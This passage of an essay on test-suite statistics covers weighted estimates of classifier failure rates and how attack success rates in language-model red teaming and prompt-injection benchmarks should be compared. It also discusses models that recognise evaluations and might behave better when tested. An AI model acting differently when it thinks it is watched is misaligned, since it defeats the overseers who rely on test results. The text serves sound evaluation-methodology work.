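The developer retrains the classifier, and its failure rate on the same 1,000 inputs falls to 5%, but its failure rate on the other 9,000 rises to 2%. It now fails on 50 + 180 = 230 of the 10,000 inputs, or 2.3%. The tester's detection rate has fallen by two thirds, although the classifier has become slightly less reliable. Real networks can also trade one kind of accuracy for another. For example, the networks retrained on shifted data lost 27 points on their original task.

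The rate can also fall if retraining leaves the network wrong just as often but more confident, because DeepGini then misses more of its mistakes.

### Weighting the results

A tester can look for failures and still estimate the failure rate by correcting for the way the suite was put together. Suppose the tester labels 100 inputs from each group in the original example. On average, the suite contains 15 failures from the uncertain group and 0.56 from the other, which gives a raw rate of about 7.8%. The uncertain inputs make up half the suite but only a tenth of the inputs in use. Weighting each group by its size gives

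(1,000 × 15% + 9,000 × 0.56%) ÷ 10,000 = 2.0%

A single suite won't give exactly this answer, because 100 inputs can't contain 0.56 failures. If the tester finds 15 failures in the uncertain group and none in the other, the estimate is 1.5%. One failure in the other group raises it to 2.4%. The method is unbiased, meaning its estimates average to the true rate over many samples.

How the tester divides the 200 labels affects both the number of failures and the accuracy of the estimate. The typical error in this table is the standard deviation of the weighted estimate:

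| Uncertain inputs / others | Failures found | Raw rate | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 180 | 4.0 | 2.0% | 0.9 |
| 69 / 131 | 11.1 | 5.5% | 0.7 |
| 100 / 100 | 15.6 | 7.8% | 0.8 |
| 190 / 10 | 28.6 | 14.3% | 2.1 |

The even split finds about four times as many failures as sampling in proportion to group size, and its estimate is slightly better. A tester using simple random sampling would need about 340 labels to match that estimate. Finding failures and estimating reliability conflict only when the tester shifts even more of the labels to uncertain inputs. With 190 uncertain inputs and 10 others, a single failure among the 10 adds nine percentage points to the estimate.

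If the tester labels only uncertain inputs, no weighting can recover the overall rate, because the suite contains no information about the other 9,000 inputs. Weighting works only if every input has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Selecting only the inputs ranked highest by DeepGini or DSA doesn't meet this condition.

### How DeepEST looks for failures and estimates accuracy

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, applied weighting to a method that seeks failures. They argue that a representative sample wastes labels and can make a model look more reliable than it is. In one of their experiments, 18 of 30 small random samples contained no failures, so each of those 18 gave an estimated accuracy of 100%, although the network was 99.05% accurate.

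The DeepEST method picks the first input at random. At each later step, it has an 80% chance of making a weighted draw that favours suspicious inputs, such as those where the network's confidence is below 0.7. Otherwise it picks a remaining input at random, so every input has some chance of being selected, even if it looks safe.

DeepEST then estimates the failure rate from each step:

estimate at step k = (failures already found + y ÷ q) ÷ N

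N is the number of inputs in the pool, y is 1 if the new input fails and 0 if it passes, and q is the chance of DeepEST picking that input at that step. Suppose DeepEST has found 10 failures in a pool of 10,000 and now picks an input with q = 1/500. If the input fails, the estimate is (10 + 500) ÷ 10,000, or 5.1%. If it passes, the estimate is 0.1%. Each step's estimate is crude, but DeepEST averages the estimates from all steps, and the average is unbiased.

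Confident mistakes make DeepEST's estimate unstable. When DeepEST can reach such an input only through a random draw, the chance of selecting it is about 1 in 50,000. If it is selected, the formula gives an estimate of about 500% for that step, which is impossible as a failure rate and adds 2.5 percentage points to the average over 200 tests.

Guerriero and colleagues tested DeepEST on five combinations of network and dataset, selecting 200 inputs and repeating each experiment 30 times. One version used confidence to decide which inputs were suspicious, and another used DSA. A third used likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA), which scores how rare an input's activity inside the network is compared with the training data. The last version combined confidence and DSA. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, which had a true failure rate of 1.32%, the results were:

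| Method | Failures in 200 tests | Raw rate | Typical error of the method's estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.8 | 1.4% | 1.0 |
| CES | 2.0 | 1.0% | 0.7 |
| DeepEST with confidence | 65.1 | 32.6% | 1.3 |
| DeepEST with DSA | 37.6 | 18.8% | 1.1 |
| DeepEST with LSA | 24.1 | 12.1% | 0.8 |
| DeepEST, combined | 24.1 | 12.0% | 0.3 |

(The errors follow from the paper's precision ratios and the spread of the failure counts under random selection.)

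The combined version of DeepEST found almost nine times as many failures as random selection, and its estimate had about a quarter of the error. With confidence alone, DeepEST found nearly half of the network's 132 failures, and its estimate was only slightly worse than the one from random selection. Without weights, the same suite would have given an error of about 31 points.

The results for the other networks were less favourable. The combined version was more precise than random selection in three of the five experiments and less precise in two. The confidence version was less precise in all five. For a VGG16 network on CIFAR10, the confidence version's mean squared error was about seven times that of random selection, so a random sample of fewer than 30 images would have given an equally good estimate.

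According to the abstract, DeepEST detects 5 to 30 times as many mispredictions as existing methods. But for the two least accurate networks, even the confidence version found only two to three times as many as random selection. Guerriero and colleagues explain that DeepEST suits rare failures, whereas these networks failed on 19% and 30% of the images.

### Simpler designs in DeepSample

In *DeepSample*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) compared DeepEST with seven other sampling methods on 11 networks. One of their new methods, stratified sampling, sorts inputs into ten groups by a signal such as confidence and weights the groups by size, as in the worked example. It takes more tests from groups that are large or whose signal varies widely.

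Another new method, simple unequal probability sampling (SUPS), gives each input a chance πᵢ in proportion to how suspicious it looks. For n tests from a pool of N, it estimates the failure rate as

(1 ÷ n) · Σ zᵢ ÷ (N · πᵢ)

where zᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. A failure on an input that was ten times as likely as average to enter the suite counts as a tenth of a failure. One that was ten times less likely counts as ten.

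With confidence as the signal, 200 tests contained these average numbers of failures:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Stratified | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| SUPS | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

Stratified sampling was the safest choice for estimating accuracy. It was among the best three methods in 22 of 24 rankings, which covered different tasks, suite sizes, datasets and signals. SUPS was among the best three in 23 of 24 rankings that combined estimation error with the number of failures. These counts don't show the size of the differences, which were often too small to be statistically significant. On CIFAR100, with confidence as the signal, stratified and random sampling both gave significantly better estimates than SUPS.

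In the later study, DeepEST was never among the best three for estimation. This seems to contradict the 2021 results, but the later study tested DeepEST with confidence, DSA and LSA separately and left out the combined version that had done best in 2021. Most of the networks were also much less accurate, so failures were no longer rare.

Two-stage unequal probability sampling (2-UPS) had the most erratic estimates. It chooses a group in proportion to the group's total suspicion, then picks an input from it at random. Like the tester with the 190 / 10 split, it takes few inputs from the groups that look safe, so a confident mistake makes the estimate spike. On one MNIST network, the median error of 2-UPS was similar to that of other methods, but its root mean squared error was by far the worst. A tester who ran it once might get a good estimate or a very bad one, with no easy way to tell which.

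### Why Zhang and colleagues found such large errors

Zhang and colleagues report an average error of 22.68 points for DeepEST on classification. The error was 26.35 points for a LeNet-5 with the same 98.68% accuracy as the one in Guerriero and colleagues' 2021 study. In that study, most versions of DeepEST had typical errors of about one point or less on the same task. Differences in suite size and in how the two groups averaged errors can't explain a gap that large.

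The likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues didn't weight the results. They describe calculating accuracy directly from the selected suite and mention no correction. Their numbers also fit an unweighted estimate. DeepEST's suites for LeNet-5 contained 34.75 failures per 125 tests, a failure rate of 27.8%. Subtracting the true failure rate of 1.3% leaves 26.5 points, almost exactly the reported error. The same calculation for LeNet-1 gives 25.3 points, and the reported error is 25.57.

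Labelling more tests reduces noise but doesn't remove a bias towards failures. For one network tested on film reviews, increasing the average budget from 125 to 750 labels reduced the error of random selection from 4.12 points to 1.29, as one would expect if the error came from chance. DeepEST's error fell only from 24.17 points to 22.28.

DeepEST did much better on the steering networks than on other tasks, though its error of 1.95 points was still higher than the 1.60 for random selection. Its suites contained an average of 38.9 failures, only slightly more than the 38.3 in random ones, so leaving out the weights would have done little harm.

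Zhang and colleagues suggest that the large errors may arise because DeepEST's use of DSA over-selects failures. That explains why the suites weren't representative, but the DSA version in the 2021 study also over-selected failures, and weighting kept its typical error near one point. Confirming that the weights were missing would require checking the code. Until then, the 22.68 points are evidence against using DeepEST's raw failure rate as an estimate, a use that Guerriero and colleagues never proposed. The results for CES and PACE don't have this problem, because those methods are meant to produce suites that need no weights.

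### What weighting cannot repair

Weights correct for the difference between the suite and the pool, but not for a difference between the pool and the inputs the model receives in use. In the worked example, suppose uncertain inputs make up 30% of real use instead of 10%. The failure rate is then 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 0.56%, or 4.9%, while the weighted estimate is still 2%.

If the tester learns the new proportions, the same 200 labels can give a new estimate. The tester can monitor the proportions without labels, using the model's confidence. But the new estimate is valid only if the failure rate within each group stays the same. A new camera might make the model fail more often on images that it classifies with confidence, and the tester would have to label some of those images to find out. If the pool contains no images of a certain kind, such as night scenes, they have no chance of being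 selected, and weighting the other images can't correct for their absence.

Changes in data over time can greatly affect a model's failure rate. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one malware detection network failed on 0.77% of apps from 2017, the year its original test data came from. When apps from 2018 made up half the pool, it failed on 3.67%. Even a perfect estimate from the 2017 pool would have been almost five times too low for the mixed pool.

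Guerriero and colleagues argue in the 2021 paper that a sample chosen only to be representative risks overestimating accuracy if conditions drift, and that looking for failures helps. A developer may well learn from a failure-rich suite about troublesome inputs that could become common. But the suite's weighted estimate is still an estimate of accuracy on the old pool, and the paper's experiments measured accuracy on the same pool the tests were drawn from.

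Generated tests are harder to weight than selected ones. A PGD image has no known share of the operational distribution, and for most systems that share is probably close to zero. A developer can report how often the attack succeeds, but can't convert that into a failure rate in ordinary use. Weighting can also magnify labelling errors. In the worked example with 100 tests from each group, wrongly marking one correct answer as a failure adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimated failure rate if the test comes from the uncertain group and 0.9 points if it comes from the other.

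A model's average failure rate is less useful when the model faces an attacker. If a model fails on 2% of ordinary inputs, someone who finds one of those failures can submit it repeatedly, and the model will fail every time. The developer needs to know how hard it is for an attacker to find a failure. A suite built to fail measures this better than a random sample does, but only for the attacks the tester tried.

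### An experiment on using one suite for both aims

The easiest check would be to recalculate Zhang and colleagues' DeepEST results using the selection probabilities. If the error for LeNet-5 fell from 26 points to about one, the conflict between the studies would largely disappear.

A larger experiment would use pools in which every input has a reliable label, so the true failure rate is known. Researchers would draw hundreds of suites of the same size by random sampling, stratified sampling, SUPS and both the confidence and combined versions of DeepEST. For each suite, they would report the number of failures, the raw rate, the weighted estimate and a 95% confidence interval. About 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. If far fewer do, a developer can't rely on the estimate for a release decision, even if it is right on average.

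Some pools should contain many inputs that the model gets wrong with high confidence, since these cause the largest errors in weighted estimates. A method would serve both aims if it found several times as many failures as random sampling, estimated the failure rate at least as well with the same number of labels, and did both on these harder pools too. The combined version of DeepEST estimated the failure rate at least as well as random sampling in three of five experiments, so success on a fixed pool seems possible but not guaranteed.

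The researchers should then compare each estimate with the failure rate on data collected months later. They would also need to draw a fresh sample after any retraining, because sampling weights can't correct for a model that has been trained on the old sample and its labels.

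## When two detection rates can be compared

A suite that badly overestimates how often a model fails in use can still show that one model is weaker than another, provided both models are tested with the same suite. In practice the tests often differ, most visibly in the red teaming of language models, where testers try to make a model do something it should refuse. They call the detection rate the attack success rate, and they use it to claim that one model is safer than another or that a new attack works better than an old one.

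Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing rates. The rates have to estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each rate has to measure its quantity accurately. They argue that comparing mismatched quantities is like comparing three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one, a mismatch that a larger trial wouldn't fix.

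### What has to match

| Feature | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Model | One model runs alone and another runs behind safety filters |
| Starting inputs | One suite makes clearly forbidden requests and another makes borderline ones |
| Permitted changes | One attack may change each pixel by 0.1 and another by 0.3 |
| Effort per test | One attack gets a single attempt and another gets 392 |
| Oracle | A keyword rule judges one set of answers and a language model judges the other |
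| Suite size | One method picks its 100 likeliest failures and another picks its 1,000 likeliest |

A tester comparing two models or two attacks should keep everything else the same.

"Model" has to mean the whole system as the tester ran it. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but when the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Safeguards can differ too. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic compared its own models, without additional safeguards, with rival models on their public services, which may have had some. If that difference mattered, it probably favoured the rivals.

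The starting inputs can be faulty even when both sides of a comparison use the same ones. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a study of 17 attacks by Chu and colleagues. One asked about the subscription model of adult websites. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged two to be clearly harmless, seven to be borderline, and one to ask for something that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. A model that answers a harmless request is behaving correctly, but the test counts the answer as a failure. Comparing topics is also risky, because a higher rate for adult content than for crime may only mean that the adult-content requests were milder.

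For images, a distance limit usually defines the permitted changes. For language models, the tester must specify what the attacker can know and do, including whether the attacker can practise on the target. One benchmark in the Opus 5 card measures prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads during a task. It uses 1,130 attacks from contestants in a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Anthropic marks the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable because contestants had attacked that model while devising them.

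Suite size matters most when a method picks the most likely failures first, because its detection rate then tends to drop as the suite grows, as DeepFeature's did.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has probability p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For the same model and the same attack, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, over 100 attempts.

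Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in a published comparison. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (not the group behind DeepFeature) had reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for a rival attack. Their attack sampled 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the rival attack sampled only one. Even a 1% chance of success per answer gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392. A fairer comparison would also have sampled 392 answers per request for the rival attack.

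Repetition alone can account for a large part of an attack's apparent success. Chu and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model once each, and it complied with 31% of them. The best of the 17 attacks they tested scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each unaltered request, and the model complied at least once with 83% of them. The two groups used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Anyone who reports an attack's success over 50 attempts should also report the success rate of 50 plain repetitions.

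The formula can't reliably convert a rate for one attempt into a rate for many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for three numbers of attempts, which the formula increasingly overestimates:

| Attempts | Reported success | Success if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

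The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt in each of 100 scenarios, while model B always fails in one scenario and never fails in the other 99. With one attempt per scenario, both have an expected failure rate of 1%. After 100 attempts per scenario, A has failed at least once in about 63 scenarios and B in one. If attackers can keep trying, B is much safer, and a developer also knows which failure to fix.

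Anthropic's card reports both kinds of rate for coding tasks. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. "Thinking" means that the model reasons at length before acting, and "probes" are filters that look for hidden instructions in what it reads:

| Model, with thinking | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
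| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 |
| Mythos 5 with probes | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 |

Adding probes to Mythos 5 cut the number of successful attempts from about 36 to 33 out of 8,000, but the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11. Both changes could be due to chance. Even so, the success rate per attempt and the success rate per scenario can move in opposite directions, so a reader needs to know which one a headline figure uses.

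### Errors by the judge

People can't read every answer when a test includes thousands of attempts, so the oracle is often another language model, which testers call a judge. Let α be the true rate. Let TPR be the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. For one attempt per test, Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that a tester should expect to observe:

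observed rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Suppose a model fails 20 of 1,000 tests, a true rate of 2%. A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of passes will flag 18 of the 20 failures and 49 of the 980 passes. The observed rate is 67 in 1,000, or 6.7%, and almost three quarters of the flagged answers are acceptable. Solving the formula for α gives the correction:

α = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR) = (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 2%

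The correction is very sensitive to errors in the FPR. If the tester estimates that the judge wrongly flags 4% of acceptable answers, the corrected rate is 3.1%, but if the estimate is 6%, the corrected rate is 0.8%. When failures are rare, the tester therefore has to check many acceptable answers by hand to estimate the FPR accurately.

Using the same judge for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the observed failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its passes, but catches 90% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its passes.

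Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a fixed rule judged the answers. When ChatGPT judged them, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing features of an answer such as its style could raise by up to 24 percentage points the share of harmful answers that a judge missed. If a judge never flagged a passing answer, but caught 90% of one model's failures and only 66% of another's because of their different styles, two models that each failed 20% of the time would have measured failure rates of 18% and about 13%, and the second would wrongly look safer.

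*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four language models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. Correcting for false alarms also changed the ranking of attacks. On one small model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction.

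The near-chance accuracy probably doesn't apply to all answers, because people labelled only those that a fifth judge had flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. The percentages in the paper's text must be swapped, since it gives 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. If the counts are right, about 78% of the answers the fifth judge flagged were harmless, which is a strong reason to distrust uncorrected rates.

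The paper corrects a rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. In the example with 1,000 tests, this gives 6.7% × 18/67, or 1.8%. This is below the true rate of 2% because the correction removes false alarms but doesn't restore the two failures the judge missed.

False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a model never fails, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of its answers, independently each time. The chance of at least one flag in 15 attempts is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%, so a tester who stops at the first flag would wrongly record a failure in more than half of the scenarios. Checking flagged answers by hand avoids this. For some tasks, a program can check what the model did instead of judging what it wrote, as in Anthropic's browser tests.

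### Sampling error

Even with a perfect oracle, the rate depends on which tests happened to enter the suite. For n independent tests and an observed rate p, the usual 95% margin is approximately

1.96 · √( p · (1 − p) ÷ n )

A rate of 65% on 100 tests has a margin of about 9 points, so the data are compatible with true rates from roughly 56% to 74%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests.

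The margin of error is wider for a difference between two rates than for a single rate. If one model fails 65% of a suite of 100 tests and another fails 55% of a separate suite of 100, the difference is 10 points with a margin of about 13.5, so chance could explain it. Running both models on the same 100 tests can give a clearer answer. If the first model fails every test that the second fails, plus ten more, the models disagree on ten tests and all ten favour the second model. Chance would produce a result that lopsided in only about one in 500 comparisons. If each model fails many tests that the other passes, say 30 for the first and 20 for the second, the same 10-point gap is weak evidence, and a reader can't tell which case applies from the two percentages alone.

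Repeated attempts in one scenario aren't independent tests. In Anthropic's computer-use evaluation, 0.54% of 2,800 attack attempts on Opus 5 with thinking succeeded. The formula gives a margin of about 0.3 points. But all 15 or so successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, and a different set of 14 might have contained none like it, or three. If the 14 were a random sample of possible scenarios, the share in which the attacker could succeed might be from 0.2% to 34%.

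When Anthropic ran Opus 5 without thinking, the measured attack success rate was 0.39% with the probes off and 0.43% with them on. The difference was one additional success in 2,800 attempts, which the card calls indistinguishable from noise. A result of zero needs the same caution. No attack broke Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios when its strongest safeguards were on, but if the scenarios were independent, a true rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20.

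### Success against variety in automated red teaming

Testers often train a language model to write attacks. If they reward it only for succeeding, it can learn to repeat whatever has worked, so a suite generated later in training may have a higher success rate but expose fewer of the target's weaknesses. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, observed that earlier methods typically produced successful attacks or varied ones, but rarely attacks that were both. They also rewarded their model for differing from its past attempts, which increased variety while the attacks remained effective.

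Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for when the attacker's variety begins to narrow. The experiment ran for 24 rounds of training under three conditions. In one, the attacker faced a fixed defender; in another, the defender trained alongside it; and the third halved the learning rate. After 12 rounds, the score for how much variety the attacker had retained was 0.496 against the fixed defender and 0.891 against the one that kept learning. Training the defender delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it.

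Tava attributes the narrowing mainly to the reward. Successful attacks were less varied than the full set of attacks, and training favoured attacks that outperformed others in their group, so each round narrowed the attacker's range. New attacks that resembled earlier successes also succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, which reinforced the narrowing.

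A higher success rate doesn't always come with less variety. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that among its trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to have more varied successful attacks. However, the untrained model's successful attacks were on average slightly more varied than those of the best of the trained attackers. Training may therefore reduce variety overall, even if the best attackers lose the least. A reader can't infer variety from the success rate.

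### Retesting after training on failures

Developers also train language models on the failures they find, so they need to retest on new attacks, as with image classifiers. Tava's study provides a partial test of this kind, because the defender kept training as the attacker wrote new attacks. Even after an update to the defender, new attacks close to earlier successes kept their advantage of 10 to 15 points, so the updates evidently hadn't removed the weaknesses behind those successes. The advantage is a difference between two groups of attacks on the same defender, so it doesn't show how much training lowered the overall success rate.

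*GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained an automated red teamer through self-play to find weaknesses that the company could fix before wider release. If GPT-Red's success rate drops after such a repair, the model might only have learned to resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to use, so the retest should include an attacker that was not used in the repair.

### When a model recognises the test

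A low detection rate may also not hold in real use if the model can tell when it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The study measured whether models could recognise tests when asked, but it didn't establish that they behave better when they do.

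If models behave better when they recognise a test, the effect on comparisons could be large. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of attacks when they believe the situation is real and never fail when they recognise a test. One recognises 80% of the tests and the other 50%. Their measured failure rates are 2% and 5%, although they would be equally unsafe with a real attacker they didn't mistake for a test. More attempts wouldn't correct this error. Testers can reduce it by building scenarios from real use and checking whether a model can distinguish them from ordinary work.

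A model can also do well on a test because its training data included the test. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a developer who adds a benchmark to the training data before measuring the next version. The developer measures both versions the same way, but the two results don't mean the same thing.

### The case for the rate under a fixed protocol

The rate is still useful to a developer who tests successive versions in the same way. Once the scenarios and judge exist, another run takes little work, and other people can repeat it. The rate also responds to real changes. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of attempts that succeeded in the coding tests fell from 7.03% to 0.56%, and the number of scenarios with a success fell from 23 to 13. A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the attacker had trained on earlier models, and if these included Opus 4.8,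 part of the drop may reflect attacks that fitted the old model better.

A flawed judge can still rank two versions correctly if its error rates stay the same. In that case,

observed difference = (TPR − FPR) · true difference

With the judge from the earlier example, true rates of 2% and 4% become 6.7% and 8.4%. Both measured rates are far too high, but they are in the right order and the gap between them is 1.7 points instead of 2. The developer only has to check that the new version hasn't changed its style in a way that affects the judge.

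A fixed protocol also becomes less able to distinguish models as they improve. Anthropic retired an older prompt-injection benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. A new version can distinguish models again, but its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, so a developer should run at least one old model on it.

### What to report

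Current reports often omit details needed for a comparison. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's document for Opus 4.8 showed how success grew with the number of attempts, while OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score. Details also get lost when others repeat a result. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same 2.3% without the number of attacks. A reader who took 2.3% as the rate for a single attack would expect a rate of about 29% within 15 attacks, if the attacks were independent.

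Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to define what they are measuring, choose quantities that support the intended comparison, check that the requests are really harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. A usable standard would turn this into a short list of things to publish with every rate:

- the exact model version, its settings and its safeguards;
- where the starting inputs came from, and whether anyone developed the attacks against this model;
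- what the attacker could see and change;
- success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, both per attempt and per scenario, with the counts behind each percentage;
- the definition of a failure, and the judge's two error rates on a hand-labelled sample from each model;
- a margin of error that treats attempts in the same scenario as related;
- a measure of variety, and the result of any check for test recognition.

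For small experiments, readers also need each run's result. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports these results and gives interval estimates rather than only an average. Developers may have good reason to keep successful attacks private, but they can still publish a numbered table of passes and failures without the attack text. If two developers ran the same private suite, such tables would let outsiders compare the models test by test.
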